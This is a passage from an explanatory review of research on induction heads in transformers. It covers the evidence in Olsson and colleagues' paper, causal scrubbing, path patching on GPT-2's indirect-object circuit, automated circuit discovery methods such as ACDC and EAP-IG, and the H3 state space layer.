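| Single heads do more than copy | Some | – | – | Plausibility |
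| | Majority | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should help, and could generalise | Some | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| | Majority | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | Some | – | – | Analogy |
| | Majority | – | – | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the stronger claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models. Most people care about the paper because of the claim about large models, but that grade depends entirely on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves. No other evidence for the stronger claim in large models rates above "weak".

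### The bump in the training curve

Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. The token-loss difference rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues place this "phase change" between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for a large model, although they give roughly 1 to 3 billion in their details on the small models. In the same window, a few heads in each of these models went from low prefix-matching scores to high ones. Neither change occurred in the one-layer model.

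The change also shows up in the ordinary loss curve as a short stretch where the loss falls unusually fast, the only part of the curve that is not convex. This is notable because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, and a skill such as arithmetic could emerge without visibly changing it. Among the small models, this is also where the loss of deeper models first separates from that of a one-layer model. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that one-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues think a lack of induction heads is a plausible reason.

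To see how the models' predictions changed overall, the researchers measured each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They treated each snapshot's losses as a vector and used principal component analysis to plot the snapshots along the two directions in which they varied most. Each model's snapshots, in training order, form a path across the plot. This path turns sharply during the phase change for all the multi-layer models, but not for the one-layer model.

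Individual tokens show more clearly what the models were learning. On the opening of the Harry Potter book, most of the changes involved repeated text. The models became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of a repeated "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley" and they now predicted a "D". This mistake is more informative than the success because many kinds of improvement could help a model finish a familiar name, while a model that has just learned to copy whatever came next last time should make exactly this error. The authors note that this is only one paragraph and offer it as an illustration.

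"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also lists reasons why the timing might mislead. The most serious is that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may share a cause. During the phase change, a model may first learn to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then appear at that point, and so would any other mechanism that needs several layers. Some of those other mechanisms might do much of the in-context learning, and the curves would look the same as if induction heads did it.

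The timing is also much less precise for the large models, which have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, with the step number doubling from one snapshot to the next. Judging by the number of tokens per step, most of these models have just one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so two changes a billion tokens apart could seem simultaneous.

Another problem is that all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. If something in the data set off the change, it would do so in all of them at the same point, and the 34 models would be less like 34 independent observations. The team retrained the small models on a dataset of books alone and saw the same pattern, which makes an accident of one dataset less likely. They also checked the training settings, and the only scheduled change that overlapped with the window was in the learning rate, which rose over the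 first 1.5 billion tokens and was still rising when the window began in the small models.

Aoyama and colleagues later offered a simpler explanation for why models of different sizes change at about the same point in training. In their experiments, batch size and context length predicted when induction heads formed, and model size made no significant difference. Models that share these settings should therefore form induction heads after about the same number of tokens. This makes the agreement between small and large models less surprising, but it doesn't rule out an effect of data order or show whether the heads cause the improvement in in-context learning.

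Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the window. They note that attributing all of this to induction heads would assume that nothing else useful formed at the same time.

### The same score for tiny and enormous models

After the phase change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is nearly the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues found this odd and checked whether it resulted from their choice of tokens. They compared the loss at the 8,192nd token, the end of the context window, with the loss at various earlier positions, and the difference still varied only slightly between models.

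Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by a similar amount in both. If a small model's loss falls from 4.0 nats at the 50th token to 3.6 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1, both score 0.4. The large model's improvement was probably harder to achieve, because it had already made the easy predictions by the 50th token.

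This weakens the argument from timing. The model's loss at the 50th token keeps falling after the phase change, so the model may need new mechanisms just to keep the difference at 0.4. A flat score therefore may not mean that in-context learning was complete by then. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* acknowledges this and describes the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning as more solid at the phase change than at the end of training.

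It also casts doubt on the measure. A two-layer model is unlikely to pick up a task from its prompt as well as a model with 13 billion parameters can. If the token-loss difference is about the same for both, it misses much of what people mean by in-context learning in large models, and explaining it may not explain that ability. Later ablations on few-shot tasks tested this directly.

### Smearing the keys

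One-layer models have neither induction heads nor a phase change. This proves little, because they differ from deeper models in many other ways, but it suggested an experiment. An induction head needs an earlier layer only because the key at each position has to contain information about the previous token. If the architecture supplied that information, one layer ought to be enough. Olsson and colleagues therefore trained models in which each head blends the key at position j with the key at the position before:

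k_j ← σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here α is one extra learned number per head, and σ is the logistic function, which turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls this a "smeared key".

Take K R M K again, with a start-of-text token in front. Suppose a head learns a proportion of 0.1 and would, with ordinary keys, score identical tokens 4 and different tokens 0. The key at R is now nine-tenths K, so the query from the last K gives R a score of 3.6. The key at each K is only one-tenth K, so each K scores 0.4. The head therefore attends mostly to R, as the induction rule requires, without the help of a previous-token head.

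If induction heads are the main source of the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through a phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If they are only one of several sources, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, the one-layer model did go through a phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than a two-layer model without smeared keys.

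This comes closer than anything else in the paper to knowledge that transfers. The researchers used a mechanism they had found in existing models to make a falsifiable prediction about how a new kind of model would behave.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws a modest conclusion from the smeared-key experiment, that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. The paper says the change comes earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but it presents smeared-key models only with one and two layers and rates the evidence for large models as weak. The modification also isn't specific to induction. With smeared keys, a head can learn to attend to "York" only when it follows "New", which doesn't involve repetition but may well improve predictions later in a text.

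Training can also remove the incentive to copy without changing the architecture. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method called Hapax, which omits from the loss every token that a model could predict by finding an earlier match and copying what followed. This excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, or 31.7%. That share roughly indicates how often induction could be useful in ordinary text, though a model hardly needs an induction head to predict many of the repeated pairs, such as "of the".

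### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation by far their strongest evidence for the models it covers. Deleting a head can also change where later heads attend, which makes the result harder to interpret, so in their main experiments they ran each model twice. On the first run they saved all the attention patterns. On the second they set one head's output to zero and forced every head to use its saved pattern.

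With this method, an induction head keeps attending to the right token even after the experimenter removes the previous-token head it depends on, so the experiment measures the contribution of the head that does the copying, not of the two-head circuit as a whole. The paper's appendix also reports ablations that let the attention patterns change.

In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation is particularly informative in these models because only the attention heads' terms in the path expansion can use context. Attention heads must therefore account for all the in-context learning, and the only uncertainty is which heads are responsible.

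The team also compared each ablation with the phase change. They measured how the losses on their 10,000 test tokens changed between the start and end of the window, then checked whether removing a head moved the losses in the same direction. Removing an induction head moved them in the opposite direction, as though partly undoing the phase change.

Removing most of the other heads *increased* the token-loss difference. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context can contribute more, and the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. A model can therefore score higher on this measure of in-context learning by becoming worse at predicting text.

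The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP blocks, so the paper lowers its grade for the stronger claim from strong to medium. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP block that relied on the head's typical output, even if the head did nothing important. A block might also work well enough with either of two heads, which would hide the importance of both.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" leaves some results unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and the effect of removing it also resembled undoing the phase change.

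They have no ablations for the full-scale models, which the hypothesis is mainly about, so they lack the experiment that settles the question for small attention-only models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and testing each removal takes more computation, so they estimate that the total computation grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. By that formula, a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much computation.

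### Heads that do more than copy

In the large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that repeat random tokens and also do something more sophisticated. They present three such heads from the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

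(The paper gives layer 8 for the pattern-matching head in its table and layer 26 in its text.)

As expected, the literal-copying head predicts the repeated names and the repeated phrase "a small son" in the Harry Potter passage. When the researchers paste the beginning of the passage in a second time, the head predicts whole sentences.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a translation head on a sentence about a temple, given in English, then French, then German. As the head moves through the later versions, it attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. Its attention pattern is an uneven diagonal because word order differs between the languages and the head jumps to wherever the corresponding word is. The head does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and the authors guess that later layers have to process its output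 further.

For the pattern-matching head, Olah designed an artificial task. Each line contains two words and a number, such as "blue pear: 3". A month and an animal get 0, a month and a fruit get 1, a colour and an animal get 2, and a colour and a fruit get 3. To predict the number, the head should attend to earlier lines of the same type, even if they share no words with the current one. On "January bird" it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but is of a different type. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colon goes to correct positions. A head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier numbers would put about 25% on the correct ones.

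These examples make the fuzzy rule believable, and the last is a small few-shot task. They don't show how common such heads are. They also don't show how much the model relies on them, because nobody removed the heads to see whether it could still translate or sort the lines. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore rates the argument as showing that the claim is plausible.

The translation head also fits the definition less well than the paper suggests. The paper describes all three heads as scoring highly on both tests, but this head's 0.20 is not high on a scale that runs to 1. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) later separated heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole concepts. The concept heads attend to the last token of a multi-token concept, and the 2025 paper attributes word-level translation to them. If that is right, some of what looked like a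 more abstract use of the induction mechanism comes from a different group of heads.

Speech recognition provides a newer and better-controlled example. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) studied systems that convert audio into vectors and pass them to a language model trained only on text. Training the system adjusts only the small network that converts the audio and leaves the language model unchanged. They took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text and prevented them from attending to the speech. With Llama 3.2-3B, the word error rate rose from about 3.5% to between 7.1 and 8.3%, whereas blocking random heads in the same layers had no visible effect. The rate rose from about 4% to between 23 and 54% with Gemma 2-2B, but only from about 3% to between 3.9 and 5.5% with Ministral 3-3B.

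This fits the fuzzy rule well. The sound of one word followed by the sound of the next corresponds to [A\*][B\*], and the transcript so far ends in [A]. Since Fedorchenko and Alumäe chose the heads by attention alone, some may not meet the definition's copying requirement. Still, the researchers removed the heads' access to the information while the model was doing something other than literal copying, a test that was missing in 2022.

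### From the mechanism to the large models

Olsson and colleagues also argue from how induction heads work. An induction head treats the earlier text as a set of examples, finds the one most like the current situation and predicts the same continuation, which makes it a nearest-neighbour algorithm. Such algorithms improve as they get more examples. A model with induction heads should therefore predict better as the text gets longer, and the token-loss difference measures that improvement.

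If induction heads behave as described, they must contribute to in-context learning in both large and small models, but this doesn't show that they account for most of it. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues for that stronger claim only in the case of the two-layer attention-only model, on the grounds that there seems to be no real alternative. The only other candidate is simple copying heads, and one-layer models have those too without gaining much in-context learning. The paper rates this argument as weak.

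The same mechanism could in principle support the fuzzy rule. An induction head compares a query with a key, so if earlier layers have given the French and English words for "temple" similar vectors, the head can match them across languages without any change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* presents this as a hypothesis, because its methods could not reverse-engineer heads in models with MLP blocks.

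Some earlier experiments were harder to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' account. O'Connor and Andreas found that keeping the context's words in order helps a model, as one would expect if it copies sequences. But they also found that deleting everything except the nouns can improve the loss, even though the deletions should ruin an induction head's matches. Olsson and colleagues reply that the improvement occurred only when the model had been retrained on the altered text, and that the differences were small.

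The simple rule did not fully explain how induction heads behave, even in two-layer models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with the paper. His team replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by ablating the head. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. Making the induction head attend only to exact matches, or to the first token, avoided about 65%. Allowing it to match on two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

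The last of the six arguments is that large models resemble small ones. In every multi-layer model, the researchers saw induction heads forming, the same jump in token-loss difference (with similar values before and after), and the same turn in the plot of the model's losses. Lieberum also found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, publicly available models that Anthropic had not trained. Olsson and colleagues ask why, if a different mechanism takes over somewhere between six layers and forty, there is no sign of it in their measurements.

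One answer is that the main measurement, the token-loss difference, is nearly the same in all of these models however else they differ, so its constancy is poor evidence that they work in the same way.

There were also some signs that induction heads differ between small and large models. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, where their output goes straight to the logits. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most of them form in the first half of the network, which leaves many later layers that can transform their output. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but make the model less likely to predict it. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lists these heads among its unexplained observations.

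The team considers other kinds of composition the most compelling alternative explanation. A 40-layer model has 1,600 heads, and many of them could combine across layers in ways that aren't possible in a small model. If these combinations also form during the phase change, then in models above some size they might together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. Ablations could have tested this, but the team removed heads only in models with six layers or fewer.

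## 2022 to 2023: Causal tests of the induction circuit and automated circuit discovery

Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads to measure how much a model relied on them, but this did not show whether the heads worked as the two-head account describes. An important head could still get its queries and keys from somewhere unexpected. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research built two tools, causal scrubbing and path patching, that test the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. By 2023, a team that included one of these researchers, Arthur Conmy, had automated part of the search for circuits.

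### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* criticizes the practice of judging explanations of neural networks with tests invented case by case, and offers a procedure that turns any sufficiently precise explanation into an experiment. If the explanation is correct that a piece of information doesn't matter at some point in the network, replacing it there with the equivalent from an unrelated text shouldn't harm the predictions. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every replacement that the explanation permits.

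The researcher supplies a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what the model supposedly calculates, and a mapping from each step of the simple graph to a part of the model. In Redwood's toy example, the input is three numbers. Part A of the model supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines them to check whether either is. The third number and another part, C, supposedly play no role. The test then works backwards from the output:

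1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). D's answer is yes.
2. Only that answer should matter, so pick another input for which D's answer is also yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For this new input, A's answer is yes and B's is no. Compute A on any input whose first number is greater than 3, and B on any input whose second number is not. Compute C on an input chosen completely at random.
4. Treat the inputs to A and B in the same way. A should need only the first number, so take the other two from a random input.
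5. Run D and the output on this patchwork, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change. The swapped activations come from real inputs, so they keep their normal range and lose only their connection to the current input. Setting them to zero or to an average could put the network in a state it never normally enters, and the loss might then rise for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

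### What the textbook account leaves out

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood applied the method to a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. The team used attention patterns to identify a previous-token head in the first layer (0.0) and two induction heads in the second (1.5 and 1.6), with layers and heads numbered from zero. The model adds position information only to queries and keys, as Elhage and colleagues' toy models do.

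The team tested the model on web text, at tokens where copying tends to predict the next token better than bigram statistics do. They did not check whether copying would help in each passage, so a good explanation also had to cover when the heads do not copy.

The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160. When the two induction heads received an unrelated text while the rest of the model received the right one, the loss rose to 0.213. Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it closed. If L is the loss after scrubbing, the share recovered is

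(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160).

According to the textbook account, an induction head computes its queries and values directly from the token embeddings, and its keys from what the previous-token head copied from one position back. Scrubbing based on this account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The table shows the share recovered when the team scrubbed the queries, keys or values alone, and all three together.

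| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the typical effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use three consecutive tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for irregularities in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

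K-composition, the most distinctive part of the 2021 account, held up fairly well. The weakest part was the assumption that the query is just the current token's embedding. In every row, the figure for all three together is within two percentage points of the product of the separate figures (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36). The low total of 35% therefore seems to come from several moderate errors compounding rather than from any one error alone.

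The additions show what those errors were. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, which changes the current token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads probably adjust for this. Matching on several tokens also helps, as it did in Scherlis's replication. When the model reaches "urs" in a second "Dursley", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence of a repeat than a match on "urs" alone.

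Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. At the last "Democratic", for instance, one of them attends to every previous "Democratic". A first-layer head receives only token embeddings, so its output is the same whether it attends to the current token or an earlier copy. Once the team treated these heads as always attending to the current token, the queries recovered 97%.

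The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips from "ve" back to "I". It also behaves unusually after quotation marks and after "a" or "an", and when the current token is a full stop or "to". Sorting positions into typical and atypical this way raised the total from 86% to 89%.

A less specific hypothesis can score higher while explaining less. A hypothesis that permits no swaps, for example, would recover 100% but explain nothing. The team got 91% by leaving the previous-token head and the three other heads unscrubbed, but preferred a lower-scoring hypothesis that was more specific about what those heads do.

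Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that the project's main contribution was negative results. He said it had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people claimed, and that it led the group to abandon interpretability a few months later. He suspected that others had not adopted the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under similar tests.

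The negative verdict is fair if the textbook account is meant as a complete description, but the refined account still centres on the same two-head mechanism. Some people who worked on the 2022 paper guessed roughly the right figures when Redwood described the experiment to them, so they evidently knew that the simple version was incomplete.

Passing causal scrubbing would not have proved an explanation right either. The method can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out components working against the behaviour, because scrubbing those components can improve performance.

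### Path patching and a circuit for names

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis, and path patching helps to find one. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple rule produces it: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

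The team generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability 99.3% of the time.

Ordinary activation patching shows the total effect of changing a head's output, including effects that pass through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

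1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one, and save every head's output. The corrupted sentence has the same template but three unrelated names, so no name repeats.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver would now compute. Holding the other heads fixed blocks indirect routes through them, though information can still pass through MLP blocks.
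3. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value inserted at the receiver. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The researchers started with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards, using each set of heads they found as the next receiver. In total, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
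| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Replace the name movers if an experimenter removes them |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
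| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |

The induction heads have an unexpected role in this circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", they attend from the second "John" to "went", as expected. Under the textbook rule, they would then predict "went". Instead, the circuit uses their output as a signal that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads pass this information on.

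To check this, the team replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. The logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The heads' contribution therefore depended on where the name had appeared, and hardly at all on which name it was.

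The researchers did not find out how the heads encode position or examine the weights to confirm the mechanism. Still, the result limits what one can infer from the label "induction head". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend and copy as the definition requires on repeated random tokens, but on this task they matter for something other than promoting the token they attend to.

### Scoring every head

In 2022 Neel Nanda released TransformerLens, an open-source library first called EasyTransformer, which made it easy for researchers outside Anthropic to check heads on random tokens. It offers much of what Garcon had offered inside Anthropic. Users can load a public model and read or change its internal activations by name. A short program can then compute the prefix-matching score for every head from one batch of repeated random tokens.

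*Interpretability in the Wild* shows how useful such scores can be. The team scored all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. The previous-token heads in their circuit, 2.2 and 4.11, had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for prefix matching and among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the repeated token. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were in the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token.

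These scores were measured on random tokens, so they are independent evidence that the heads attend as the circuit requires. The scores alone could not show what the circuit does with the induction heads' output. They also could not be used to identify head 0.10, which attends to duplicates over short distances in English text but did not stand out on random tokens.

### How complete the names circuit was

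To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This faithfulness figure covers only attention heads, because the MLP blocks kept running. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

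Faithfulness was a weak test because a circuit could pass it while leaving out heads that the model can use. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Yet removing all three name movers from the model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The researchers suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network.

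They therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses for a task, the circuit and the full model should perform about equally well after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly.

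Knowledge of the circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. The team tested this by adding a sentence about the right person, such as one saying that Mary had a good day. With this addition, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

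### ACDC: automating the search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that several projects had followed the same steps. Researchers chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, and decided which parts of the model to treat as units. Then they repeatedly patched connections, discarding those that made little difference.

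ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, does the patching. It represents the model as a graph G whose nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges are the connections between them. H is the circuit found so far, and it starts as a copy of G. The algorithm goes through the nodes from the output back to the input and does the following for each incoming edge:

1. Remove the edge temporarily, by replacing what passes along it with its value on a corrupted prompt. Call the result H_new.
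2. Compare the output probabilities with those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. Delete the edge for good if D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ.

The threshold τ controls the size of the circuit. A larger τ deletes more edges.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be greater than 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect-object task, the circuit they show contains only heads from the circuit researchers had found by hand. Both comparisons use the earlier human work as the correct answer, but Conmy and colleagues caution that this work probably includes unnecessary edges and misses important ones.

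The induction test used a small language model and prompts such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". At one threshold, ACDC recovered a previous-token head (0.0) and two induction heads (1.5 and 1.6), the same head numbers as in Redwood's test. ACDC's circuits of more than about 20 edges matched the full model slightly better than circuits with the same number of edges from two rival methods.

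Conmy and colleagues also ran all three methods on a reset network as a control. Under some settings, the two methods other than ACDC still found subgraphs that scored well, which suggests that they are somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist. But ACDC's result on the induction task depended on the order in which it visited the edges.

Rediscovering three known heads is a good check on an algorithm, but it adds little to what is known about induction. ACDC returns a graph, and a person still has to work out what each part does. The graph would not show, for example, why the induction heads' queries depend on other first-layer heads.

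### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. If u is an earlier component and v a later one, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge between them is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂F/∂x_v,

where z_u is u's output on the original prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, x_v is the input to v, and F is the measure of success. The gradient gives the rate at which F changes with v's input, and multiplying by the size of the change gives the estimate. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. Syed and colleagues called this edge attribution patching, or EAP.

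The estimate is accurate only if F changes at a steady rate, and attention weights often don't. Gradient-based saliency can fail on induction heads for the same reason. Suppose an induction head gives the correct position a score of 10 and three other positions a score of 0. If corruption lowers the 10 to 0, the weight on the correct position drops by 0.75, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.0014. The estimate would make a connection the head depends on look unimportant.

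Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, which means it averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the corrupted and original inputs. In the example, averaging the rate at scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives an estimated drop of 0.77, close to the true value.

Researchers still use EAP-IG. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used it to extract circuits for six tasks from five models, and found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were not specific to their tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery methods.

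### What the researcher has to choose

Someone has to choose a task before using any of these tools. Olah noticed the bump in the loss curve before anyone had connected it with a task, and none of these tools would have found it. They also need a source of replacement activations, a measure and a unit of analysis.

| Tool | Replacement activations | Measure | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal scrubbing | From inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis | Usually loss | Any division of the computation |
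| Path patching | From a corrupted prompt | Logit difference | Attention heads and their queries, keys and values |
| ACDC | From a corrupted prompt, or zeros | Usually KL divergence | Edges between components |
| EAP-IG | From a corrupted prompt, with the effect estimated | Any measure that has a gradient | Edges, components or single neurons |

These choices can greatly affect the results. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges in a known circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 when it used activations from corrupted prompts and measured KL divergence. The score fell to 0.59 with logit difference instead of KL divergence, to 0.54 with zeros instead of corrupted activations, and to 0.45 with both changes.

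On two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, however, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with corrupted prompts. The correct circuits in these models are known for certain, but the setting that works best on them may not be right for a trained language model.

Relying on a single measure also makes some components hard to find. The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer, so a search for components that improve performance discards them. ACDC missed them entirely when it optimised logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

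Newer methods have not removed this dependence. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which calculates a similar product but replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Repeated runs of ACDC on one copying task can also produce different circuits, although Bayat Makou and colleagues found that these circuits carried out the same computation.

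## 2022 to 2025: Using induction heads to design models and training data

By the end of 2022, researchers outside interpretability were citing induction heads as a reason to build models differently. If a design worked because of what people knew about the circuit, that would be good evidence that the understanding transfers. However, some projects borrowed only the name and used it for a test of whether a model can recall what followed an earlier token. A model can pass that test by any mechanism, and an engineer can use the test without knowing how an induction head works.

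### Alternatives to attention

Attention is expensive on long texts. Each position attends to every earlier one, so the cost of training grows with the square of the length, and a model generating text has to store keys and values for everything so far. A state space model (SSM) instead carries forward a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i
y_i = C x_i + D u_i

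Here u_i is the input, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. These models had done well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on text.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two synthetic tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then one of the letters, and must give the matching number. Fu and colleagues chose the tasks because of Olsson and colleagues' work, though Ba and colleagues had already used associative recall in 2016, before transformers existed.

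Two existing SSMs did badly on the induction task and imperfectly on the other. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models struggle to retain the token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across a sequence. They designed a layer called H3 to do both:

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The layer computes Q, K and V from its input, as attention does, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the solution that Fu and colleagues construct for associative recall, SSM_shift delays the keys by one position and SSM_diag keeps a running total. In the sequence J R M J, when the layer reaches R, it multiplies the delayed key for J by the value for R and adds the product to the total, which in effect stores R under J. At M, it stores M under R in the same way. When J appears again, its query retrieves R.

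This is the induction rule in a single layer. The delay plays the role of the previous-token head, much as smeared keys do in a transformer. Fu and colleagues say that mechanistic studies of transformers informed the design, and their appendix sketches how two attention layers solve the same task. They also borrowed from linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less compute and already multiplies keys by values and sums the products.

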